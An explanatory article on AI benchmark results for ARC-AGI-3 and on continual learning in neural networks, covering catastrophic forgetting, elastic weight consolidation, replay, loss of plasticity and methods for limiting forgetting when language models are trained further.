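One reading is that the standard score measures the model, while the higher score measures the model plus software that makes up for a weakness. The Foundation's original rules followed this view. It argued that a future AGI would not need special help with each new kind of task, and it had good evidence that scores achieved with harnesses can be misleading. With software written by researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another public game the model scored 0% with or without the software. The researchers had developed their software on three other games, and its built-in strategies helped with only some of the rest.

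The opposite reading is that the standard harness gives models a handicap that people don't have, since human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI similarly complained that the official test, on which Sol scored 7.8%, discarded the model's reasoning after every action.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness that was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the test. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. The Foundation now publishes both scores.

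By this rule, Astra's 99.9% counts, because keeping its own reasoning gives the model no information about the games. It is also the better estimate of how well the complete system can learn a new game. The standard score is more useful for comparing models, but many reports mixed the two measures by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's standard score of 7.8%. On the standard score, Astra got 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. When both kept their reasoning, Astra got 99.9% and Sol 38.3%, so the improvement is large on either measure.

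### Faster than the median person

Astra's notes show that, unlike the models of the spring, it wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used this to track the position and plan moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, who had long argued for combining deep learning with symbols, welcomed this but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. On average it needed 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. By the test's measure, it learns these games about twice as fast as people do.

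That measure covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it counts moves within a game but not pretraining or earlier practice on other games. The people had less reason to save moves, because the Foundation paid them $5 for each game they solved, however many actions they took. Astra was also expensive. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A human participant received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 to $21 a game with the bonus.

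Practice on similar games may explain some of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, where it improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used, and the result applies to Opus 5, not Astra.

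Even so, the hidden games differ from the public ones and from each other, so practice would help only if it taught a fairly general skill at learning games. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that Chollet said a rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. The best score then rose from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

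### From games to ordinary work

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. The Foundation disagreed. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called the model meaningful progress towards generalisation, but noted that the games are closed worlds where the same action always has the same effect. Most jobs have no such fixed rules, and a worker often can't tell whether a task has succeeded until much later.

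Other tests did not show a similar gain. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, the same score as Sol. Live Science reports that it did worse than Sol on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a general ability to learn new tasks, one would expect an increase from 7.8% to 62.7% to be accompanied by clearer gains on other tests.

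According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis also found that Astra was worse than Sol at customer support for banking, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents, but better at long knowledge-work tasks.

This kind of work requires specialist knowledge and judgment, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that a model is slow to learn. Marcus suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and would do best where answers can be checked.

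The Foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. Faisal reports that the test's tasks will require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

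## Learning one task after another in small networks

A network that keeps what it learns may lose what it knew before, unlike a model that discards its changes after each ARC puzzle. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen used simple addition to show how fast this loss can happen.

McCloskey and Cohen's network first learned the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. It then trained only on the 17 sums that contain a 2. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that correct answers to the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten and to zero after 15. At first, the network even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belonged to both sets. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of units, other learning rates and freezing some of the weights, but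 none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough.

People forget more gradually than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. After the same amount of new training, people still remembered half of the old pairs, while the network got almost none right.

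### How a new task undoes an old one

A model with two weights, a and b, is again enough to show the cause of forgetting, and a new pair of tasks can also show how the remedies work. In task A, the model outputs a and the correct answer is 1. In task B, it outputs a + b and the correct answer is 0. Setting a = 1 and b = −1 solves both tasks. The loss is half the squared error, and both weights start at zero.

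1. Training on task A raises a to 1. Task A doesn't use b, which stays at 0.
2. On task B the output is now 1 instead of 0. The loss is ½(a + b)², and its slope is 1 for both weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers a to 0.9 and b to −0.1.
3. Training continues until a = 0.5 and b = −0.5. Task B is solved, but the output on task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

Lowering b alone would have solved task B without harming performance on task A. But the gradient of task B contains no information about task A, so it changes both weights equally.

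French traces forgetting to the same shared weights that allow networks to generalise. This creates a trade-off between stability, the ability to preserve old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to learn. A lookup table is perfectly stable but can't generalise to a new case. Some early remedies made fewer units respond to each pattern, so that new patterns shared fewer weights with old ones. The networks forgot less but also generalised less well.

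Some networks that failed every old question could still relearn the answers very quickly, so part of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. Prior training can also prevent catastrophic forgetting. When researchers first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular subject, later learning no longer caused such forgetting, because the new examples closely resembled the old ones.

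In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by having two memory systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to the neocortex, which learns slowly and combines them with existing knowledge. This theory of complementary learning systems explains why the brain might need both structures, but having both may not always prevent forgetting. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds and then after 8. When the interval returned to 40 seconds, they adapted no faster than before, as if they had forgotten it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

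### Protecting the important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has a different inspiration in biology. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its brain cells grow stronger and stay that way while it learns other things. Erasing them erases the skill. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, imitated this by making the weights that matter most for old tasks harder to change. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

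L_B(θ) + (λ/2)·[F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + …].

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ.

F comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to a weight. To estimate it, the program takes examples from task A and calculates how steeply the log-probability of the network's answer changes with the weight. It then squares this slope and averages over the examples. Near a minimum, F also equals the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply errors grow as the weight moves away from its old value.

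In the two-weight model, the curvature of task A's loss is 1 for a and 0 for b. EWC therefore minimises

½(a + b)² + (λ/2)·(a − 1)².

Both terms are zero at a = 1 and b = −1, so the model learns task B and keeps task A.

EWC works less well when the old task uses both weights, as in the introductory example, where a + b had to be 1 and then a had to be 0. The first task leaves a = b = 0.5, and both weights have F = 1. With λ = 1, EWC settles at a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, so the old output is 0.75 instead of 1 and the new one is 0.25 instead of 0. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 would solve both tasks, but EWC does not raise b to make up for the drop in a, because F is calculated for each weight separately. Kirkpatrick and colleagues accepted this simplification because tracking every pair of weights would take far too much computing in a large network.

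They tested EWC on permuted digits, a series of tasks made from MNIST. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in one fixed, random way, so the network must learn to recognise the same ten digits in a new scrambled form. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence and its error rate rose only modestly. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the test and added rotated digits, in a study also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting and found that it slightly slows the learning of new tasks.

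In a harder test, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single DQN on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times. Each game counted for at most 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training. The network learned to play several games with EWC, though it scored less than ten separate DQNs would have. It also had some help, including a few weights reserved for each game, a short-term store of recent play, and a component that worked out which game was on the screen.

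To find out why it fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise in directions that were completely unimportant according to F should not have lowered the score, but it did. F had therefore underestimated how much some weights mattered.

### Replaying old examples and adding capacity

Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the training on a new one, as the hippocampus does in the 1995 theory. In the two-weight model, the combined loss of tasks A and B is ½(a − 1)² + ½(a + b)², and gradient descent on it reaches a = 1 and b = −1. Replay also solves the pair of tasks on which EWC reached only a compromise, because training on old examples can adjust b to make up for changes in a.

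The simplest form stores some of the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical for large numbers of tasks, since the store would have to grow with each one, and privacy rules can forbid it. Generative replay stores no data. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, describe how it works:

1. A second network, the generator, learns to produce images like those of the first task.
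2. When the next task arrives, the generator produces imitations of the old images, and a saved copy of the main network labels them.
3. The main network trains on the new images and the labelled imitations together. During the fifth task, the new images count for one-fifth of the loss and the imitations for four-fifths.
4. The generator trains on the same mixture, so that it doesn't forget the old images either.

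The remaining approach gives each task its own weights. A progressive network adds a new column of layers for every task, and connections from the older columns let the new one use what they have learned. The older columns no longer change, so the network can't forget the earlier tasks. But the network keeps growing, as the essay *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* points out, and ten tasks need ten columns. The system also needs a way to select the right column.

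### When the system is not told which task it faces

That last requirement turned out to matter for other methods too. Van de Ven and Tolias divided MNIST into five tasks of two digits each, such as 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. After training on all five in order, they tested the networks in three ways:

- The network is told which pair a digit belongs to and chooses between the two.
- It is not told the pair, but only has to say whether the digit was the first or second of its pair.
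- It has to say which of the ten digits it sees.

In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) repeated the comparison with more methods and added CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that they split into ten tasks of ten classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Stored replay kept 100 images per class, out of about 6,000 per digit and 500 per photograph class.

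| Method | Digits, pair given | Digits, first or second | Digits, which of ten | Photographs, task given | Photographs, which of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| A separate small network per task | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 9.7 |
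| A generative model for each class | – | – | 93.8 | – | 46.8 |
| Training on all tasks together | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

EWC almost matched joint training when the task was specified, but it was hardly better than ordinary training when the network had to identify the digit without that information. Its 20.6% accuracy in the second case is about what a network would score by getting the last pair of digits right and everything else wrong. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest this happened because the network learned to tell 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3, but never had to tell 1 from 2. Protecting the old weights preserves old distinctions but can't create new ones between digits that never appeared together. Replay puts all the digits seen so far into the same training batches, so the network can learn to tell them apart.

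Tests on permuted digits had not revealed this weakness because every task has the same ten possible answers. EWC averaged 94.3% over ten tasks without being told which permutation it faced, but scored 25.0% when it also had to identify the permutation.

Even the good results in the first column are less impressive than they look. Dividing the available weights among separate small networks, one for each task, prevents forgetting entirely, and this did slightly better than EWC on both sets of images. When the task is known, a method for continual learning should therefore also use what it learned in one task to do better at another, and few of the methods did.

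Generated replay did badly on photographs, which are much harder to imitate than digits. The best result on photographs came from training a small generative model for each class, so that adding a class leaves the other models unchanged, and choosing the class whose model best fits a picture. This method also used frozen layers already trained on similar photographs, much like the frozen features that worked well in few-shot learning.

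More complicated uses of stored images rarely beat simply mixing them into training. In 2020 Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania took this simple approach to an extreme with GDumb, a method that fills a small store with examples as they arrive, keeping the classes balanced. At test time, it trains a new network from scratch on the store alone. GDumb makes no attempt at continual learning, because it discards everything it has learned except the examples. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that it still outperformed many sophisticated methods on the standard tests. A network could evidently pass those tests by remembering a few good examples, so passing them is poor evidence that a network can build on its earlier learning.

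### Losing the ability to learn

Starting again from scratch also avoids loss of plasticity, in which a network can become worse at learning new tasks after a long series of earlier ones. This is a problem even if the network doesn't need to remember the old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues studied it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), using thousands of small tasks made from ImageNet. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 pictures. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except those of the output layer.

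At first the networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they were only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some were worse. The tasks did not get harder on average, so the networks had become worse at learning.

In another experiment, a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. It kept training on all the old pictures, so forgetting could not explain a poor result. At first, its training on earlier classes made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

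The worst failure was in reinforcement learning. A simulated robot ant learned to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps, and it adapted less well after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every example, the loss has zero slope with respect to the unit's incoming weights, so gradient descent can't change those weights to make the unit active again. The network's weights had also grown, and the remaining units had become more alike.

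Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing the least useful units:

1. After each training step, it updates a score for every hidden unit: utility ← 0.99 · utility + 0.01 · |output| · (total size of the outgoing weights). A unit that is usually silent, or that later layers ignore, gets a low score.
2. From time to time it picks the unit with the lowest score in a layer, leaving out units that are still new.
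3. It gives that unit fresh random incoming weights and sets the outgoing weights to zero. The new unit has no effect until training finds a use for it.

The method rarely replaces units. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 steps, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. It also did best on the ImageNet tasks. When a small penalty on large weights was added, the ant kept improving throughout the experiment with constant friction.

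The results of Dohare and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that gradient descent needs a continuing source of randomness. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks without any random changes. But on CIFAR-100, the network that fell behind already had such a penalty. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points to another part of the cause. It found that deep networks with only linear units don't lose plasticity, though they can represent only linear relationships.

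### Sudden changes and larger models

Most of these experiments switched abruptly from one task to the next. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) argued that this exaggerates the problem, because real conditions usually change slowly. They gave MNIST images new random labels for each task. With sudden switches, a network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks. When the old labels faded into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

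Liu and Mou also compared existing remedies, and none worked on every task. Resetting dormant units helped moderately with images but did poorly on language tasks, probably because transformers use smoother units that rarely become fully inactive. Adding noise while shrinking the weights showed the opposite pattern. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) proposes a penalty that discourages each layer from stretching or squashing its inputs. The penalty preserved plasticity in both image and reinforcement-learning tests, and it can revive dead units.

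Sudden change can't be the only cause, since the ant lost its ability to walk even though the floor never changed. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, found further evidence in text. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation, switching after every 5 billion tokens. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

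Practice on other languages at first helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually it made all of them slower to learn it. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights did so only after the seventh. The effect was small, and differences between the languages often obscured it. Mixing all eight languages from the start helped, as Liu and Mou would expect, but three of the smaller models still lost plasticity. For one of them, mixing delayed the point at which it became worse than at its first test from 320 billion tokens to 475 billion.

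Dormant units can't fully explain the decline in learning either. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the model with 53 million weights became dormant, but the model with 12 million weights kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese even after its share of dormant units had stopped rising.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269,

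where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights. This fits an earlier study, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

They concluded that size alone can't prevent the problem. But a larger size may postpone it for a long time. For a trillion weights, the same formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, more than leading models are thought to train on. That is a very long extrapolation, because such a model would be over 3,000 times larger than any they tested.

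## What language models forget when they are trained further

The later stages of a language model's training use very different data from pretraining. If language models forgot as fast as the addition network of 1989, these stages would erase most of what they learned in pretraining. Lampinen (2026) points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that these training pipelines would then not work.

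Models may still forget a lot during further training. A model's average score can stay the same if it forgets one fact and learns another, but the new fact doesn't help someone who needs the old one. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models one question at a time in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*.

### Counting answers one by one

Harmon and colleagues collected nearly 30 pairs of open models, each pair being one model before and after further training. Both models in a pair answered the same questions from 12 public benchmarks, divided into about 100 smaller tests. Forgetting is the share of all questions that the model got right before the training and wrong afterwards. Gains are the share that went from wrong to right. A model that loses 80 answers out of 1,000 and gains 80 others has the same average as before, but its forgetting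 is 8%.

Many of the questions are multiple choice, so some apparent losses are lucky guesses that turned out differently the second time. Harmon and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. Let a be the accuracy before training, b the accuracy afterwards and k the number of options. For every k − 1 wrong guesses, one should be right by luck, so the share of lucky answers before training is (1 − a)/(k − 1).
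2. A lucky answer becomes a loss if the model gets the question wrong afterwards. The expected share of such losses is (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b).
3. Subtracting this from the raw forgetting gives the corrected figure. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and raw forgetting is 10%. Before training, lucky answers made up 6.7%, which is the 20% error rate divided by three. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%, so the corrected forgetting is 8%. The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.

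Even the correct calculation may subtract too little for lucky guesses. It assumes that the model later gets 30% of the luckily answered questions wrong, the same rate as for questions in general. But a model that had to guess before training will often have to guess again, and a guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. If the model guessed again on all these questions, luck would explain 5 points of the loss, leaving only 5% as real forgetting. The study may therefore overstate forgetting somewhat.

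Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate from 10 to 20%, and high above that.

| Further training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate in all subjects | Low |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained model to follow instructions | Low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
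| Training a pretrained model to reason | Mostly low, but moderate in general knowledge and high in culture | Moderate to high, mainly in mathematics and logic |
| Training an instruction-following model to reason, with little data | Low | Low, except in mathematics |
| The same, with a lot of data | From low to high | From low to moderate |

Larger models usually forgot less. In the last row, models trained on a broad mixture of subjects showed low to moderate forgetting, while those trained only on code showed high forgetting. Model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training, did not reliably prevent forgetting.

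### Why earlier studies found more forgetting

Seven of the ten earlier studies that Harmon and colleagues list found severe forgetting. In one of them, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell by about 10%. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes another experiment in which training on a series of new tasks also weakened models' ability to follow instructions and their safety training.

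Part of the difference comes from the training data. In many of these experiments, researchers trained a model on one narrow task after another, whereas developers of general models tend to mix many subjects. Lampinen adds that developers often smooth the change between stages with an intermediate dataset. They may also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, or update only some of its weights.

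Pretrained models forget less than models trained from scratch, and Lampinen notes that this advantage grows with model size. In wider networks, the gradients of different tasks are also closer to perpendicular, so a training step that helps one task disturbs the others less. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in a space of N weights is typically about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.00001 for ten billion. Real gradients are not random and overlap more than this, but the calculation shows why extra weights can help.

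One of the earlier studies found the opposite effect of size, with forgetting increasing as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. This may be because larger models start with more knowledge to lose. The chance correction implies that a model scoring 40% on four-option questions answers only 20% of them without guessing, while one scoring 70% answers 60% without guessing. But Harmon and colleagues usually found less forgetting in larger models, so the difference in initial knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

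### Skills that remain but don't come out

A model that answers wrongly after further training may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a program, or put the answer inside the program. Other models replied with a number when asked for the letter of an option. A few examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

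Kotha and colleagues likewise concluded in a 2024 study that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt more than it erases the model's abilities. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, this would mean that fine-tuning on code makes the model treat "write a program" as a much more probable task, even when the user asks for something else.

Lampinen describes similar evidence from inside networks. After a network's performance on an old task collapses, its inner layers often still contain information about that task. The damage tends to be greatest near the output, and retraining the output layers can restore much of the old performance.

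A language model's output layer has a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, which helps determine how likely the model is to produce that token. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the rows for tokens missing from the new training data. When a model trains on Korean text, for example, many English tokens never appear.

Their remedy changes one setting in Adam, a common method for updating weights. In simplified form, each step is

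η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is its typical size and ε is a small constant. Each step slightly lowers the probability of tokens that never appear, and Adam can turn even a tiny gradient into a large change. If the gradient stays at 0.000001 and ε is 0.00000001, the step is 99% of the full learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 reduces it to about 1%.

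Raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable experiments, without harming the new learning. The study covered models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. In one experiment with Korean, combining this change with replay removed 80% of the forgetting. Restoring the changed rows after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, perhaps because the rest of the network had already adapted to them.

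### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to limit how much of a model can change. It freezes a layer's weight matrix W and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

new layer = W + B·A.

If W is 2,048 by 2,048, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, B is 2,048 by 32 and A is 32 by 2,048, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, about 3% as many as W contains. Removing the correction restores the original layer exactly.

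Developers can keep a separate adapter for each task, which prevents tasks from overwriting each other, but the system must then choose the right adapter. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), notes that this separation can also prevent one task from helping another.

A single adapter that keeps learning gives much less protection. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, using 64 paraphrases of each fact. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA.

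Their own method, sparse memory fine-tuning, selects a small set of weights for each new fact. In the middle of the model, a memory with a million slots replaces part of one layer. For each token, the model looks up the best-matching slots and combines their contents, much as attention combines information from earlier tokens. It learns a fact in three steps:

1. While the model processes the paraphrases, a program counts how often it uses each slot.
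2. The program scores each slot by (share of lookups) × ln[1,001/(n + 1)], where n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also used that slot.
3. Gradient descent changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores. All other weights stay fixed.

If the model uses a slot in every batch of ordinary text, ln(1,001/1,001) is zero, so the slot scores zero however often the model uses it for the new fact. Such a slot may help with grammar, for instance, so changing it could do widespread damage. If the model uses a slot in only nine of the batches, the logarithm is about 4.6.

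With this method, the NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods. The model also forgot less than with the other methods when it learned from a stream of 1,824 passages. But both tests involved facts, which a model could also look up in a document, and Lin and colleagues had not yet shown that the method works for skills such as programming.

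Their model also had its memory from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead added memory layers to pretrained models. It reported minimal forgetting with this method, while ordinary fine-tuning severely damaged the models' performance on tasks such as the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K.

### Staying close to the original model

How much a model forgets may depend more on how its answers change than on how many of its weights change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They trained copies of a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a 7-billion-weight robot-control model on picking up a can.

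Reinforcement learning on a new task left performance on other tasks almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on examples could reach similar scores on the new task, but it caused substantial forgetting.

To explain this, they measured the change in the models' answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = sum over possible answers of p_new · ln(p_new / p_old),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after training. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3.

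- Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers that the model already produces. Ideally C disappears while A and B keep their proportions, ending at about 0.86 and 0.14. The divergence is 0.36.
- If every example answer happens to be B, fine-tuning raises B to 1. The divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30.

Both models are now always correct, but the second has moved more than six times as far from the original. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, this distance explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, or 96% when the old and new probabilities were swapped in the calculation. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when the changes were weighted by the Fisher information that elastic weight consolidation uses.

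Reinforcement learning is not the only way to limit forgetting. When the researchers fine-tuned the digit network on the correct labels closest to its original behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues found no clear difference between the two methods in the released reasoning models they studied, perhaps because those models also differed in many other ways.

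Each model in *RL's Razor* learned only one new task. *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* describes a longer test by Lai and colleagues, in which an image-and-language model with 7 billion weights learned seven tasks in a row. After fine-tuning on examples, the model had an average accuracy of 54%. With reinforcement learning, it did about as well as when it was trained on all seven tasks together.

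Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that this model was two to seven years newer than the datasets, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. They tested reinforcement learning on a sequence of five tasks from 2025, including medical images, geometry and financial charts, and found substantial forgetting.

They also argued that the KL divergence should be measured on the old tasks, because a model can stay close to its earlier behaviour on new questions but still change on old ones. Their formula limits how far the average reward on an old task can fall:

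drop ≤ R · √(T·D/2),

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, T the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and D = 0.0002, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. With answers of up to 10,000 tokens, the limit is 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. It is therefore of little use for models that reason at length unless D is extremely small.

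Measuring D also requires old data, which may no longer be available. Luo and colleagues instead identify the weights that changed most during each task and penalise later changes to them. This method resembles elastic weight consolidation but requires less computation, and it reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tested.

### Distilling a context into the weights

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but often only a set of good examples is available. Context distillation is another way to use such examples. It trains a model to answer as if a certain text were in its prompt.

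Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this idea in a method called self-distillation fine-tuning. Two copies of the same model act as student and teacher:

1. The student receives a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher receives the question together with an expert's answer as an example. For each token in the student's answer, it calculates how likely each possible next token would be.
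3. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so that the teacher improves too.

The student trains on its own answers, so it changes less than it would by copying the expert's wording. On tool-use problems, the original model solved 42% without an example and 100% with one. Showing it an example also shifted its behaviour about half as much, measured by KL divergence, as fine-tuning on the examples did.

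The table shows results for a model with 7 billion weights. The last two columns give its average on six older tests, which was 65.5 before further training.

| New task | Score before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Older tests, ordinary fine-tuning | Older tests, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
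| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on science questions, more than half of the model's total decline on the older tests came from one instruction-following test, where its score fell from 74.3 to 35.3. The average decline may therefore overstate how much knowledge the model lost.

In another experiment, one model learned all three tasks in turn. It kept its earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill when training moved to the next task.

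The method can also teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's pretraining. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after further pretraining on the articles. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98%, 80% and 7%.

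Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better for one with 7 billion and seven points better for one with 14 billion. It also needs about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning and takes four times as long. Student models sometimes learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text" even when they were given no text. It was also hard to use the method to teach a model to write out long reasoning if the model did not already do so.

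### Layers that learn at different speeds

All these remedies treat learning from a prompt and changing the weights as separate processes. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) at Google describe them as two extremes of the same process. A transformer's attention responds to every new token, while its other layers stay fixed after training. The paper compares this to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

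The Hope design adds intermediate update speeds. One part of the network learns how to change its own weights as it processes text. Its output passes through a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. In a text of 100,000 tokens, for example, one block might update every 1,000 tokens and another every 10,000, giving 100 and 10 updates. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned. The slow blocks keep information longer, so they can help restore part of what the fast blocks have lost.

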